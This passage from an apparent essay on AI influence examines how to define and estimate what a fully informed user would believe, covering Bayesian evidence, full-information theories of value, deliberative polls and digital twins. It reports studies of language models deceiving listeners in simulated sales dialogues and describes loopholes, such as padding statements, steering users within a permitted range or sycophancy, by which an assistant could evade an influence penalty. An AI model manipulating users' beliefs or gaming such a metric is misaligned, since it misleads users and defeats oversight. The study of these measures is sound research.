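Beliefs about the two medicines mostly fall under this exception. A fully informed user doesn't have to have every possible illness to know whether the medicines are dangerous together, because she can rely on records of what happened to other patients. She doesn't need exceptional mental capacity either, since somebody else can count the cases and give her the totals. Two informed versions of her could have quite different tastes and characters and both arrive at 0.95.

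The order of learning also matters less. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Suppose the user starts with odds of 1 to 3, a credence of 0.25. One study multiplies her odds by 9 and another divides them by 3. She ends up with even odds, a credence of 0.5, whichever study she reads first. People may give too much weight to whatever they hear first, but that is an error of reasoning, and b* already assumes competent reasoning.

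The question about the church contains several claims, and the arguments affect them differently. Whether a manuscript is as old as the church teaches is much like the question about the medicines. Whether she would be happier after leaving is also a matter of fact, though it concerns her future feelings. If 70 out of 100 people much like her were happier two years after they left, her informed credence might be around 0.7. She could reach it from their reports without living both lives, even if the reports didn't convey what either life feels like.

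The claim that leaving would be better for her is different. On a full-information theory, it is true if her informed self would want her to leave. If her possible informed selves disagree about that, and none is more authoritative than the others, the theory makes the claim neither true nor false. An informed credence in it then can't be accurate or inaccurate, and all the difficulties that Sobel, Rosati, Horne and Carlsmith found with wants apply to this belief too.

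### One rational credence or several?

Even on a plain factual question, evidence alone doesn't determine what a reasoner should believe. Under Bayes' rule, her final credence also depends on her prior, the credence she held before she saw the evidence. If rationality permits only one prior, then that prior and the evidence together fix her final credence. The Uniqueness Thesis implies that only one prior is permitted, which permissivists deny.

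Roger White argued against the permissivists in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence at a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. A pill that gave her one of these beliefs at random would then leave her with a rational belief, so she might as well take it instead of weighing the evidence. This seems absurd, since the pill has no connection with what the defendant did, and White concluded that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

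In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Miriam Schoenfield replied that the juror isn't choosing at random. People have standards for weighing evidence, which might include how far to favour simple explanations, and each person thinks her own standards are a good guide to the truth. The juror therefore has a reason to follow hers instead of taking the pill. She can still accept that a juror with different standards is rational to reach the opposite view.

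Schoenfield's reply is convincing about the juror, and it also fits the informed baseline fairly well. If the evidence permits credences of both 0.6 and 0.9, an assistant that uses flattery to move a user from 0.6 to 0.9 has done roughly what White's pill would do. If the standard is only that a credence be permissible, there is no reason to object. But b* is what this particular user would believe if informed, and her own standards can lead her to 0.6 even if other people could rationally believe 0.9. Permissivism is therefore compatible with a single b* for each user.

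But many users don't have standards that exact. A woman asked how likely a herbal remedy is to interfere with her heart medicine might reply "not very" and be equally comfortable with a probability of 0.1 or 0.4. Even if White's thesis were true, it wouldn't help a designer much here, because the designer would still have to find out what the one rational prior was.

### How evidence narrows the range

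Suppose her prior for the claim about the remedy is vague between 0.1 and 0.5. She then learns of a study whose result was nine times as likely if the remedy interferes as if it doesn't. At the bottom of the range, her odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a credence of 0.5. At the top, they rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a credence of 0.9. Her informed credence is therefore higher than before, but it is vague between 0.5 and 0.9, which is just as wide a range.

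More studies of the same strength soon change this if they are independent. Four articles about one study count only once. The last column of the table assumes that it is also reasonable to regard the studies as worthless, and there the bottom of the range stays the same however many studies are added.

| Favourable studies | Range if the studies clearly favour the claim 9 to 1 | Range if they might be worthless |
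|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 to 0.988 | 0.10 to 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.988 to 0.9986 | 0.10 to 0.9986 |
| 4 | 0.9986 to 0.9998 | 0.10 to 0.9998 |

In the middle column, the odds at the top of the range stay nine times the odds at the bottom, however much evidence there is. That difference matters little once both odds are in the hundreds or thousands. Even a user whose prior was one in a million would need only nine such studies to reach a probability above 0.99.

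The last column would be even worse if she could reasonably suspect that a rival company had planted the studies, and counted each one as 9-to-1 evidence against the claim. More evidence would then widen the range. After four studies, the bottom would be about 1 in 59,000, while the top would still be 0.9998.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when opinions come together in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people, with probabilities P and Q, see the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. They may disagree about how probable things are, but they must agree about which things have probability zero. Each of them can then be certain that their forecasts will merge. In symbols, after the observations x₁ to xₙ,

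max |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n grows

where the maximum (strictly, the least upper bound) covers every event A in the rest of the series.

The condition about probability zero explains the difference between open-minded and closed-minded sceptics. Suppose a sound study gives a favourable result 90% of the time if the remedy interferes and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A sceptic has a credence of 0.1 that the remedy interferes, and is certain that the studies are worthless, giving favourable results half the time whether or not it does. He therefore gives probability zero to an endless series in which 90% of the results are favourable, so the theorem doesn't apply and his credence stays at 0.1. If he gives even a 1% chance to the studies being sound, four favourable results in a row raise his credence only to 0.11, but twenty raise it to 0.99.

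But the theorem guarantees agreement only about the observations. Suppose another sceptic thinks that laboratories publish what their funders want, and that nine results in ten will be favourable whatever the remedy does. He and a believer would soon make the same forecasts about future studies, but they could disagree about the remedy indefinitely because nothing in the series distinguishes their explanations. In disputes about religion and politics, too, both sides often expect the same news but disagree about why the newspapers print it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular time, and a user who has to decide about her medicine this evening can't wait for an endless series of studies.

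### Accepting a range

A designer could simply accept that b* is sometimes a range and penalize only beliefs outside it. If the range runs from L to U, the penalty becomes

β · max(L − b1, b1 − U, 0)

After one study, L is 0.5 and U is 0.9. With β = 1, the assistant's penalty is 0.2 if the user ends at 0.3, zero if she ends at 0.6, and 0.05 if she ends at 0.95.

Carlsmith considers a similar tolerance for values. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a person bald, and few of his possible informed selves would devote themselves to maximizing helium or eating bricks. A standard can rule out many options without ranking the rest. Likewise, the range for the remedy already excludes telling the user that the remedy is certainly safe.

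Reducing the range to its midpoint is arbitrary because the midpoint depends on the scale used. The midpoint between credences of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.7. Expressed as odds, those credences are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75. The evidence supports the range rather than either of these numbers.

The main weakness of a range is that the assistant can steer users to any credence within it. Suppose users stop taking the remedy once their credence that it interferes passes 0.7. An assistant whose developer also sells the remedy could keep every user at 0.55 without penalty. With millions of users, this would be serious influence, even though each user's belief would be reasonable.

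Using the individual user's prior would prevent some of this. If she gives the claim a credence of 0.3 before hearing of the study, she would reach 0.79 by reasoning competently, and an assistant that keeps her at 0.55 distorts her belief. If she wavers between 0.2 and 0.4, her range after the study is 0.69 to 0.86, much narrower than the general one. Within the remaining range, the designer could require the assistant to present the evidence in the same way whichever side it favours. This means-based rule doesn't require anyone to decide where in the range she ought to be.

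None of this helps much when the range is 0.10 to 0.9998, because almost every belief then escapes the penalty. A company could also exploit the penalty by paying for enough criticism of the studies to make them look doubtful, which would leave assistants free to reassure people about its product. To prevent this, the designer has to decide which doubts are reasonable, and so whom to trust.

### Idealizing less

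Murphy compared the objections to full information with earlier objections to John Rawls's thought experiment, in which imaginary people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. Some critics thought these people were too detached from any particular context to decide anything, and others doubted that their decisions would bind real people. Murphy granted that a theory might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms if it required less information. He preferred to drop the hypothetical for wants and use people's actual desires. The equivalent for beliefs would be to set b* to whatever the user believes now, which would make the penalty always zero.

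Requiring less than full information works better. The evidential reading with competent reasoning requires the user to know only a specified body of evidence, such as all the studies of the remedy published by a certain date, so the user doesn't need to have lived several different lives.

Limiting the user's information has a drawback for factual beliefs that it doesn't have for wants. Horne's Greenie gets more options as she learns more, so limiting her information might make her advisor more decisive. With factual beliefs, more evidence usually narrows the range, as long as people agree about what it shows. If the named evidence contains only one study of the remedy, the range is 0.4 wide, and if it contains four, the range is about 0.001 wide. A designer should therefore idealize the user's character and mental abilities as little as possible, but include as much evidence as the assistant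 can obtain.

More evidence won't settle the claim that leaving her church would be better for the woman considering it. If her informed selves would disagree, the honest range for that claim could run from 0 to 1. An influence penalty should cover only the factual claims that bear on it, such as the age of the manuscript and how other people felt after they left. The restrictions on means would still have to cover what the assistant says about whether leaving would be better for her.

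## Does the standard favour some values over others?

An influence penalty can favour one side of an argument about how people should live, even if its designer restricts it to factual claims to avoid this, because someone still has to decide what the informed user knows and how she reasons. Suppose a user asks whether she should stop eating meat. People who know a great deal about farming disagree about this, and the developer will have customers on both sides.

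### What the designer has to decide

An informed version of her would presumably know how farmers keep pigs, how much pain a pig can feel, how meat affects the climate and people's hearts, and what would happen to farming families if demand fell. If "fully informed" means knowing everything, she would also know that butchers make traditional sausage skins from intestines, and that a politician she loathes is a vegetarian. Learning about the sausage skins might put her off meat, and learning about the politician might put her off giving it up, but neither fact seems very relevant to whether she should eat meat.

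Brandt's theory doesn't exclude such facts, because he counted information as relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants. A designer could instead include only facts that bear on whether eating meat is right or sensible, but would then leave out the pig's pain if they thought animals don't matter morally, and put it first if they thought animals do. Carlsmith asks in *On the limits of idealized values* what determines which information is relevant, and here the designer can't answer without already partly answering the user's question.

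The same fact can also affect people very differently depending on how they encounter it. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. The vivid view isn't necessarily the more accurate one, because Denny could also vividly imagine twenty years of evenings at the piano, just as the user could imagine her grandmother's Sunday roast as vividly as a slaughterhouse. Giving everything equal attention would still require the designer to choose what to count. If every creature affected gets an equal share of the time, pigs and chickens will take up most of it, and dividing the time among sides of the argument requires deciding how many sides there are.

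The informed user's judgment also depends on her mood. Carlsmith asks why an ideal judge should decide when calm rather than when emotional. Someone who thinks horror is the proper response to a slaughterhouse will want the user to decide while she still feels it, while someone who thinks squeamishness is misleading will want her to wait until it passes. Philosophers who appeal to idealized judges also disagree about how much imagination to require. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the informed person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required that she imagine her options with complete accuracy. A user deciding whether to keep buying bacon would therefore have to picture a pig's life under Lewis's requirement but not under Williams's.

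Most of the facts will have to come from experts. Vets and animal scientists can say something about pain, and nutritionists about diet, but people agree much less about who counts as an expert on whether eating meat is wrong. John Stuart Mill, whom Sobel credits with helping to inspire full-information theories, proposed comparing two things by asking people who know both. People who have lived with and without meat meet that condition, but some of them are committed vegetarians and others gladly went back to eating meat. Mill's judges also set moral considerations aside. Their preferences might help the user predict which diet she would enjoy more, but she is also asking whether eating meat is wrong.

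People can agree on the facts and on who the experts are but still disagree about what counts as good reasoning. Suppose the user gives a credence of 0.8 to each of three claims, at most two of which can be true. Her credences should add up to no more than 2, but they add up to 2.4. The table shows two ways to correct this.

| Claim | Now | If she gives up some of her principle | If she gives up some of her confidence in her habit |
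|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to buy food if producing it made animals suffer badly | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Buying supermarket pork is not wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Producing supermarket pork makes pigs suffer badly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both corrections are consistent. Even if the evidence about farms supports 0.8 for the last claim, it doesn't help her with the other two. An assistant that argued for the principle and one that argued for the habit could each claim to have made her more rational.

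Carlsmith gives a similar case about a man who thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy such a suit when the money could save a distant child. The man also sees no morally relevant difference between the two. Some people would change their view of one case to keep a simple principle, and others would complicate the principle. In science, one can defend a preference for simple theories if simple theories have tended to be true. Carlsmith points out that this defence doesn't work for values if there is no independent truth about them.

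### Insight or conditioning

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by exposing the imagined user to everything and discarding any influence that changes her other than through understanding. That requires a way to tell insight from conditioning, which is hard. In Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists, no further fact about the text settles whether a reader was right before she read it or afterwards.

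His other case is a machine that produces bliss. Regular users come to think that time in the machine is the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These are the same kind of signals that travel, good food or falling in love produce. Suppose somebody who now cares about other things learns that the machine would change his mind too. He might discover how good the experience really is, or he might develop an addiction that he is glad to have. Even a neuroscientist's full description of what happened in his brain would fit both interpretations.

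One possible test of a method of persuasion is whether it would work for any message. An orator who could convince his audience of anything is a poor source of convictions. But children become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and few people would call that brainwashing. Some manipulative messages may also work only because of their content, so the test would miss them. People usually distrust someone who can persuade an audience of anything because his success has little to do with whether what he says is true. As Carlsmith notes, that reason doesn't apply where there is no independent truth.

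Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy faces this difficulty because it relies on repetition. In an example that Velleman (1988) recounts, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles asks himself whether he would prefer the new job after this treatment. Brandt thought the answer would settle what the professor should choose. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt confused conditioning with deliberation. Much of the treatment modifies associations picked up in childhood, so on this view it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

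Suppose the user loves bacon partly because it reminds her of her grandmother's kitchen. She watches slaughterhouse films every evening for a month, and by the end the smell of bacon makes her feel sick instead of reminding her of that kitchen. An animal-rights campaigner might say the films cured her of a prejudice, and a pig farmer might say they gave her a phobia, even if the two agreed on every fact about what the films showed and how she reacted.

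A simpler case is Bernard Williams's drinker, who wants a gin and tonic but unknowingly has a glass of petrol. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, discusses a complication added by a critic, Regan Reitsma. If the man thought carefully about how petrol could end up in his glass, he might become so suspicious of waiters that he never wanted to drink in a bar again. Reitsma doubts that this fear should determine what the man has reason to do. Jurjako replies that an informed advisor can tell him to leave the glass alone without putting him through the frightening thoughts. This works because the man already has an aim and is only mistaken about how to achieve it. The reply is less helpful for the woman with the bacon, who is asking what her aim should be.

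### The watch and the ice cream

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks a person's desires determine her good should want to improve those desires first. He uses the example of a watch. Having it serviced makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a serviced watch is more likely to show the right time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and servicing it couldn't make it more accurate.

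Enoch applied this to subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them. If they idealize her wants to find out more accurately what is good for her, they seem to assume that her good exists independently of her wants. They could reply that they idealize only because informed wants give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch thought this was not enough, because one could devise many theories that gave the same answers, and a good theory needs some further reason behind it. He was also not persuaded by the fact that people ordinarily try to imagine their options fully before choosing, because he thought they do this on the assumption that there is something to discover. He allowed that subjectivists could avoid the objection by admitting that they were revising the ordinary idea of value.

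Sobel replied in 2009 that there is something to discover, namely what the options are like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers might clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that toothpaste hasn't spoiled the first spoonful. They can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win. Each precaution gives her a more accurate impression of the ice cream, and her liking then decides the result. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart may want the marriage she imagines and not the miserable one she would have. Sobel argues that her informed desires are more truly for the option itself.

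He also doubted that subjectivists idealize to rig the answers. Nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want, so idealizing would be an odd method for someone who had already decided on the answers. He didn't think informed wants had to seem alien to the person who lacks them. For example, people ask locals where to eat, and parents tell children to try something because they might like it.

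In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again asked why theorists who base value on people's responses count only some of those responses. Sobel's argument works for ice cream, where the facts about each flavour are plain and only the taster's own experience matters.

Sobel was explaining what makes a life good for the person living it, so his informed person needs to know what each option would be like for her. The user's question about meat is different, because the pig's experience on the farm is not part of what eating bacon is like for the user. A designer therefore can't use Sobel's argument to decide whether the user's informed self should imagine the pig's life. The argument also depends on an accurate forecast of every option, which Sobel had earlier doubted that anyone could have.

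Jurjako defends idealization by comparing reasons with colours. Suppose a thing is green just if an ordinary person would judge it green in normal light. Someone looking at lettuce under a red lamp can then be wrong about its colour, even though colour depends on how people respond. Idealization similarly lets people be wrong about their own reasons. Another of his critics, Attila Tanyi, objects that reasons might lose their authority if they turned out to depend on us, whereas little changes if colours do. Designers face a more practical problem, because people broadly agree about what normal light is but not about the conditions in which to judge a slaughterhouse. Jurjako doesn't assume that all rational people would reach the same conclusions, and he expects them to work out standards of good reasoning partly by negotiation.

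### Where the appeal to the user matters

Enoch's challenge is easy to answer for factual beliefs. Whether ordinary farms make pigs suffer badly doesn't depend on what the user would think after reading about them. Her belief, like the watch, is a guide to an independent fact, and better evidence makes it more reliable. But then a designer hardly needs to refer to her informed beliefs, and could use what the evidence supports as the standard or penalize false beliefs directly. Her informed beliefs make a difference mainly where the evidence permits several credences and her prior selects one.

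What the fully informed user would believe matters far more for the belief that she should stop eating meat. If the right answer for her depends on her own values, a summary of the evidence is not enough to settle it. But Enoch's challenge applies to beliefs like this one, and the choices about relevance, vividness and reasoning can change the result.

A moral realist can avoid the challenge by holding that whether eating meat is wrong is a fact independent of anyone's attitudes. The informed user's beliefs would then be a way of detecting that fact. But the designer would again have little reason to use this particular user's beliefs rather than another informed person's, and would need some way to tell whether they were accurate. That is hard to check because people disagree about which moral judgments to trust.

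### Attempts to stay neutral

The most promising reply is to confine the penalty to factual claims, and this covers more cases than one might expect. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and doesn't know that Doggo is an unconscious robot. Telling Alfred the truth corrects his mistake without changing his values. Similarly, a user who buys expensive pork because she cares about pigs may be wrong about what the label guarantees, and an assistant can correct her without taking a position on whether she ought to care. Carlsmith warns, though, that Alfred's is the only one of his eight examples that fits this pattern straightforwardly. The others, including Denny's, involve changing or ranking what a person cares about, and a penalty confined to facts would not cover them.

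Some claims, such as "This farm is cruel", mix facts and values. A designer would have to replace that claim with ones about how much space the pigs have or how often they go lame, and would still have to choose which facts to list. Suppose the user is 0.5 away from the informed credence on each of two claims: that ordinary farms make pigs suffer badly, and that many farming families would lose their livelihood if people stopped buying pork. If only the claim about pigs is listed, an assistant that explains it fully reduces its level penalty to zero and has no reason to mention the families. The reverse is true if only the claim about families is listed. If both are listed, explaining just one leaves a penalty of 0.5.

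A longer list is therefore usually fairer, though she may lose patience with it. The designer could leave the choice to her by penalizing the AI for her remaining ignorance only on questions she has raised, but she can't ask about something she has never heard of.

Publishing the specification would let outsiders find such gaps. A farmer could point out that the list omits farming families, or a campaigner could object that it omits chickens. The designer could also borrow a precaution from Sobel's ice cream test, in which the testers needn't know which flavour they want to win. He could fix general rules about evidence and reasoning before working out what they imply about meat, and then apply the same rules to every topic. This would make deliberate rigging harder, but it wouldn't make the rules neutral, and most users would never read them.

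The remaining option is to let the user choose how to idealize herself. She might ask for no films, equal attention to pigs and farmers, and two weeks to think. This respects her, but Carlsmith identifies several problems. She may be as torn about how to decide as she is about meat. She may also choose badly, since some people would adopt a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they learned anything. If she chose never to learn about farms, b* would equal her current belief.

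It is circular to say that the choice should be the one she would make if she were better informed. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. It also isn't enough for her informed self to approve of the process that produced her, because successful brainwashing could produce the same approval.

A designer can give her more freedom over values than over facts. She could decline to hear about pigs' pain, but she couldn't set b* so that the assistant was free to tell her that pigs feel none. On whether to give up meat, her informed selves could serve as advisors rather than as a target, which is how Carlsmith ends up treating his own idealized selves. When a friend worried that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could simply reject that self's values.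 An assistant could likewise offer to tell the user what other people concluded after watching the films, or after a year of working on a farm, and she could decide how much their conclusions should count. Penalizing the assistant for any distance between her view and one of those conclusions would give it a reason to make that decision for her.

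## Can informed beliefs be estimated?

Even if people agree on which claims a penalty should cover and how to reason about them, a designer still has to estimate what a fully informed user would believe. This is fairly easy when somebody already knows the right answers. It is harder for questions of opinion, and harder still when the estimate concerns one particular person or depends on facts nobody knows yet.

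### When somebody already knows the answers

Abdulhai and colleagues studied the easy case. Besides the house sale, their dialogues between language models involved a nutritionist urging a patient to live more healthily, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two negotiators dividing a set of items. The researchers listed the relevant facts in advance. The seller might know, for example, that the house is small and has no garage.

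Their formula for belief misalignment, in slightly simpler notation, is

misalignment = (E₁ − E₀) / n, where E = Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ|

For each fact i, φᵢ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and bᵢ is the listener's credence in it. E₀ and E₁ are the listener's total error before and after the conversation, and n is the number of statements the speaker made. The formula is therefore a change penalty with the truth as its baseline, averaged over the speaker's statements.

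Summing errors across features and averaging over statements both leave loopholes. Suppose a buyer starts at 0.5 on every feature of the house, and the seller uses four statements to raise her credence in a non-existent garage to 0.9. Her error grows by 0.4, which divided by four statements gives a misalignment of 0.10. If the seller adds four remarks about the weather, the misalignment falls to 0.05. If the seller instead uses one of the original four statements to tell her truthfully about the garden, and her credence in the garden also rises to 0.9, the two changes cancel and the misalignment is zero, even though she still expects a garage. A designer could close both loopholes by not dividing by the number of statements and by applying the clipped penalty to each feature separately.

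The measure still agreed fairly well with human judgement. Both it and plain belief change had correlations above 0.7 with people's ratings of deceptiveness. The correlations were lower for counts of the speaker's deceptive statements (0.672) and false statements (0.609), as one would expect if true statements can mislead.

Training with a penalty for misalignment reduced misalignment to 0.11 but made the seller somewhat less successful. A milder method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of example dialogues, reduced misalignment to 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the standard model, and kept task reward at 0.52, compared with 0.53. (These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, so they aren't differences in credence.) A developer might therefore get much of the reduction in misalignment with almost no loss of task reward. Telling a model to be truthful was less reliable, lowering one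 model's misalignment from 0.48 to 0.33 but raising another's from 0.67 to 0.75.

The experiment can't show how to find b* when nobody has written a list of facts. If a user asks about her two medicines, someone first has to decide whether the list should include the dose, her age and what she has eaten. It also can't show what human listeners would have believed, because a language model played the listener and reported the listener's beliefs. The human raters judged how deceptive the speaker was but did not record their own beliefs about the house. In the formal version of the model, the listener also assumes that anything the speaker says is very probably true. Most home buyers are more suspicious than that, and a suspicious buyer may end up with false beliefs even when the seller is honest.

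### Simulating an informed public

Political questions rarely come with a list of correct answers, so political scientists have looked for informed opinion in surveys. Larry Bartels's *Uninformed votes* (1996) used surveys from six American presidential elections to estimate how each respondent would have voted if fully informed. The method compares people from similar backgrounds who know different amounts about politics. In simplified form, the probability that someone votes for a given candidate is

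P = F( I · (a·x) + (1 − I) · (c·x) )

Here x is a list of the person's traits, such as age, income and religion, and I is her level of political information, from 0 to 1. The weights a describe how those traits relate to the votes of informed people, and the weights c do the same for uninformed people. F is a curve that turns any number into a probability. After estimating the weights, the researcher sets I to 1 for everyone and leaves their traits unchanged. If well-informed retired widows in Ohio vote for a candidate 60% of the time, and poorly informed ones 45%, every retired widow in Ohio gets a simulated probability of about 0.60, however informed she is.

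Bartels tested whether people who know little can still vote as if they were informed, by relying on cues and shortcuts, and whether their mistakes cancel out across the electorate. He found evidence against both ideas. The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate was about ten percentage points away from its simulated informed value. Many of these differences canceled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

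In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Scott Althaus used surveys from 1988 and 1992 to simulate the policy opinions of an informed public. He found that the real public looked more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others. Because some groups know more about politics than others, a survey can misrepresent what a society would want if everyone were equally well informed.

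However, these simulations compare different people, not the same person before and after she learns something. A widow who reads two newspapers a day may also enjoy arguments more than her neighbour, or trust officials less. If those traits explain her vote, giving her neighbour the newspapers would not change how the neighbour votes, although the simulation predicts that it would. Adding traits to x helps only if the survey measured them.

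Surprising results are also hard to tell from wrong ones. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, the political scientist Robert Erikson pointed out that Althaus's informed public is keener on free markets and less keen on government services, yet more supportive of taxes. That combination is unusual in American politics but coherent, since someone might want lower spending and higher taxes to reduce the national debt. Critics and defenders of the estimate can't settle the matter by checking, because there is no actual informed public to ask.

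The information in these surveys is also modest compared with the ideal. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* cites Jane Mansbridge's definition of a person's interests as what that person would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice. This is close to the knowledge Sobel thought no advisor could have. Setting I to 1 simulates someone who knows only as much about politics as the survey's best-informed respondents, some of whom probably couldn't say how a tariff affects prices.

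Another drawback of using the method to penalize influence is that it would give all the widows in Ohio the same or nearly the same b*, even if they began with very different beliefs.

### Informing real people

A deliberative poll avoids the problem of comparing different people by giving the same people information and recording how their views change. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens about several proposals. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they take the same survey again.

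*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls of this kind as a standard for AI influence. The polls had between 393 and 962 participants and covered 65 proposals, such as ending emissions from coal by 2035 or giving every adult $1,000 a month. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans to talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

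After conversations about the proposals, people's answers had moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for questions about American politics, and 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave. Some of this is probably people answering slightly differently the second time. But when the researchers averaged the changes for each proposal, proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both sets of questions, and the researchers found no evidence of it among people who had talked about travel.

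This is encouraging, and better evidence than a simulation could give, because both sides of the comparison come from people who really changed their minds. But it concerns only directions and averages. If deliberation raised average support for a proposal from 5 to 6, and an assistant raised it from 5 to 8, the directions would match, but the assistant would have left people further from the deliberated opinion than they started.

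Averages can also hide the fact that no user has moved closer to their deliberated view. For example, two users might begin at 3 and 7 on the scale. After deliberating, they would be at 4.5 and 6.5, but after talking to an assistant they are at 3 and 8. The average is 5.5 either way, so the assistant appears to match the poll exactly. But the first user is still 1.5 away from her deliberated view, and the second has gone from 0.5 away to 1.5 away.

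Something like this may have happened in the experiment. In the original polls, people's opinions became less spread out, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, and the gap between the parties did not change significantly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy might be the reason, since a chatbot may agree with a user more readily than a stranger from the other party would. They couldn't confirm this, and the increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel.

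People's opinions of the chatbots were also a poor predictor of the chatbots' influence. Participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most qualities, and DeepSeek-V3 well above some of them, but all six models had about the same effect on what people thought about the proposals.

Deliberative polls have practical limits as a baseline too. Somebody has to write the briefing materials, which raises the same disputes over relevance as the list of facts about pig farming. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the latest poll. They warn against training models to match the polls, partly because an assistant might sometimes do better. If an assistant told a user something important that the poll's participants never heard, and her beliefs came to differ from theirs as a result, such training would penalize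 the assistant.

A deliberative poll is probably the best available estimate of informed opinion on a few dozen questions of public policy, but it would be expensive to run one to estimate what a single person should believe about a herbal remedy.

### Predicting one person

Estimating b* for an individual requires a model of that person. Several research groups have built "digital twins", which are language models that receive a real person's answers to a long survey or interview and then answer new questions as that person would. The best-known data set, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and attitudes to money.

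*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that the basic twins averaged 71.7% accuracy on this data set. People's answers can change when they are asked again, so a fairer benchmark is how well people match their own earlier answers. The twins reached about 87.7% of that level, which implies that the people scored about 82%. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers examined.

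These scores sound better than they are, because much of the accuracy doesn't come from knowing the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares twins built from different amounts of information:

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All the data about the person | 0.748 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 |

Random answers score so well because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so hundreds of answers about a person added almost nothing to this score beyond facts such as her age and education. They did make the twins better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others, though the correlation was still modest.

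Results were better in some other tests. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins that reached 0.83 of people's own consistency on a general social survey when built from interviews, and 0.86 when survey answers were added. Twins with only demographic facts reached 0.74. On economic games, which require choices and not just opinions, the figure was 0.66. More careful selection of earlier answers also helped in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), where a small model predicted people's answers about product prices. Given the whole survey transcript, the model got 57.3% of the answers exactly right in one round of the survey and 55.8% in another. A representation that specified which earlier answers to use, and how, raised these figures to 62.3% and 62.6%.

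A twin can also leave the hard questions to the person. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested twins that answered survey questions for online workers only when they were more than 75% confident, and left the rest to the workers. The twins answered about half the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. The paper treats this as highly accurate, which may be fair for a marketing survey. On a scale from "certainly safe" to "certainly dangerous", an error of one point could change whether someone takes a medicine.

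All of these tests compare the twin's answer with one that the person actually gave. For b* there is no such answer, because she has never been fully informed. A designer could tell the twin to answer as if it had read every study of the herbal remedy, but couldn't check the result. The nearest thing to a test would borrow from deliberative polls. The designer could give a sample of users the studies and plenty of time, record what they concluded, and check whether twins built from their earlier answers had predicted it.

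How much these errors matter depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a user's prior for the claim that the remedy interferes with her heart medicine is 0.3, and her twin's estimate of it is 0.45. One study that favours the claim 9 to 1 raises her informed credence to 0.79 and the twin's estimate to 0.88, so the error shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09. After two such studies, it is about 0.01. But if she is a firm sceptic with a prior of 0.02 and the twin's estimate is 0.10, one study raises her credence to 0.16 and the estimate to 0.50, so the error grows from 0.08 to 0.34.

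Twins seem prone to this kind of mistake, since *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also reports that their answers vary less than people's. If twins tend to make users look more moderate than they are, the estimates will be worst for users with the strongest views. An assistant could often avoid the problem by asking the user what she thinks before telling her anything. Her answer may be rough, but it is her own, and the designer can then calculate b* from her stated prior and the evidence instead of using a twin to predict it.

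### Predicting what a conversation did to her

Calculating a penalty requires estimates of both b* and b1, the user's credence after the conversation. Researchers can ask people for b1 in an experiment, but a system in training may have far more conversations than anyone could follow up with a questionnaire. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether language models can predict b1.

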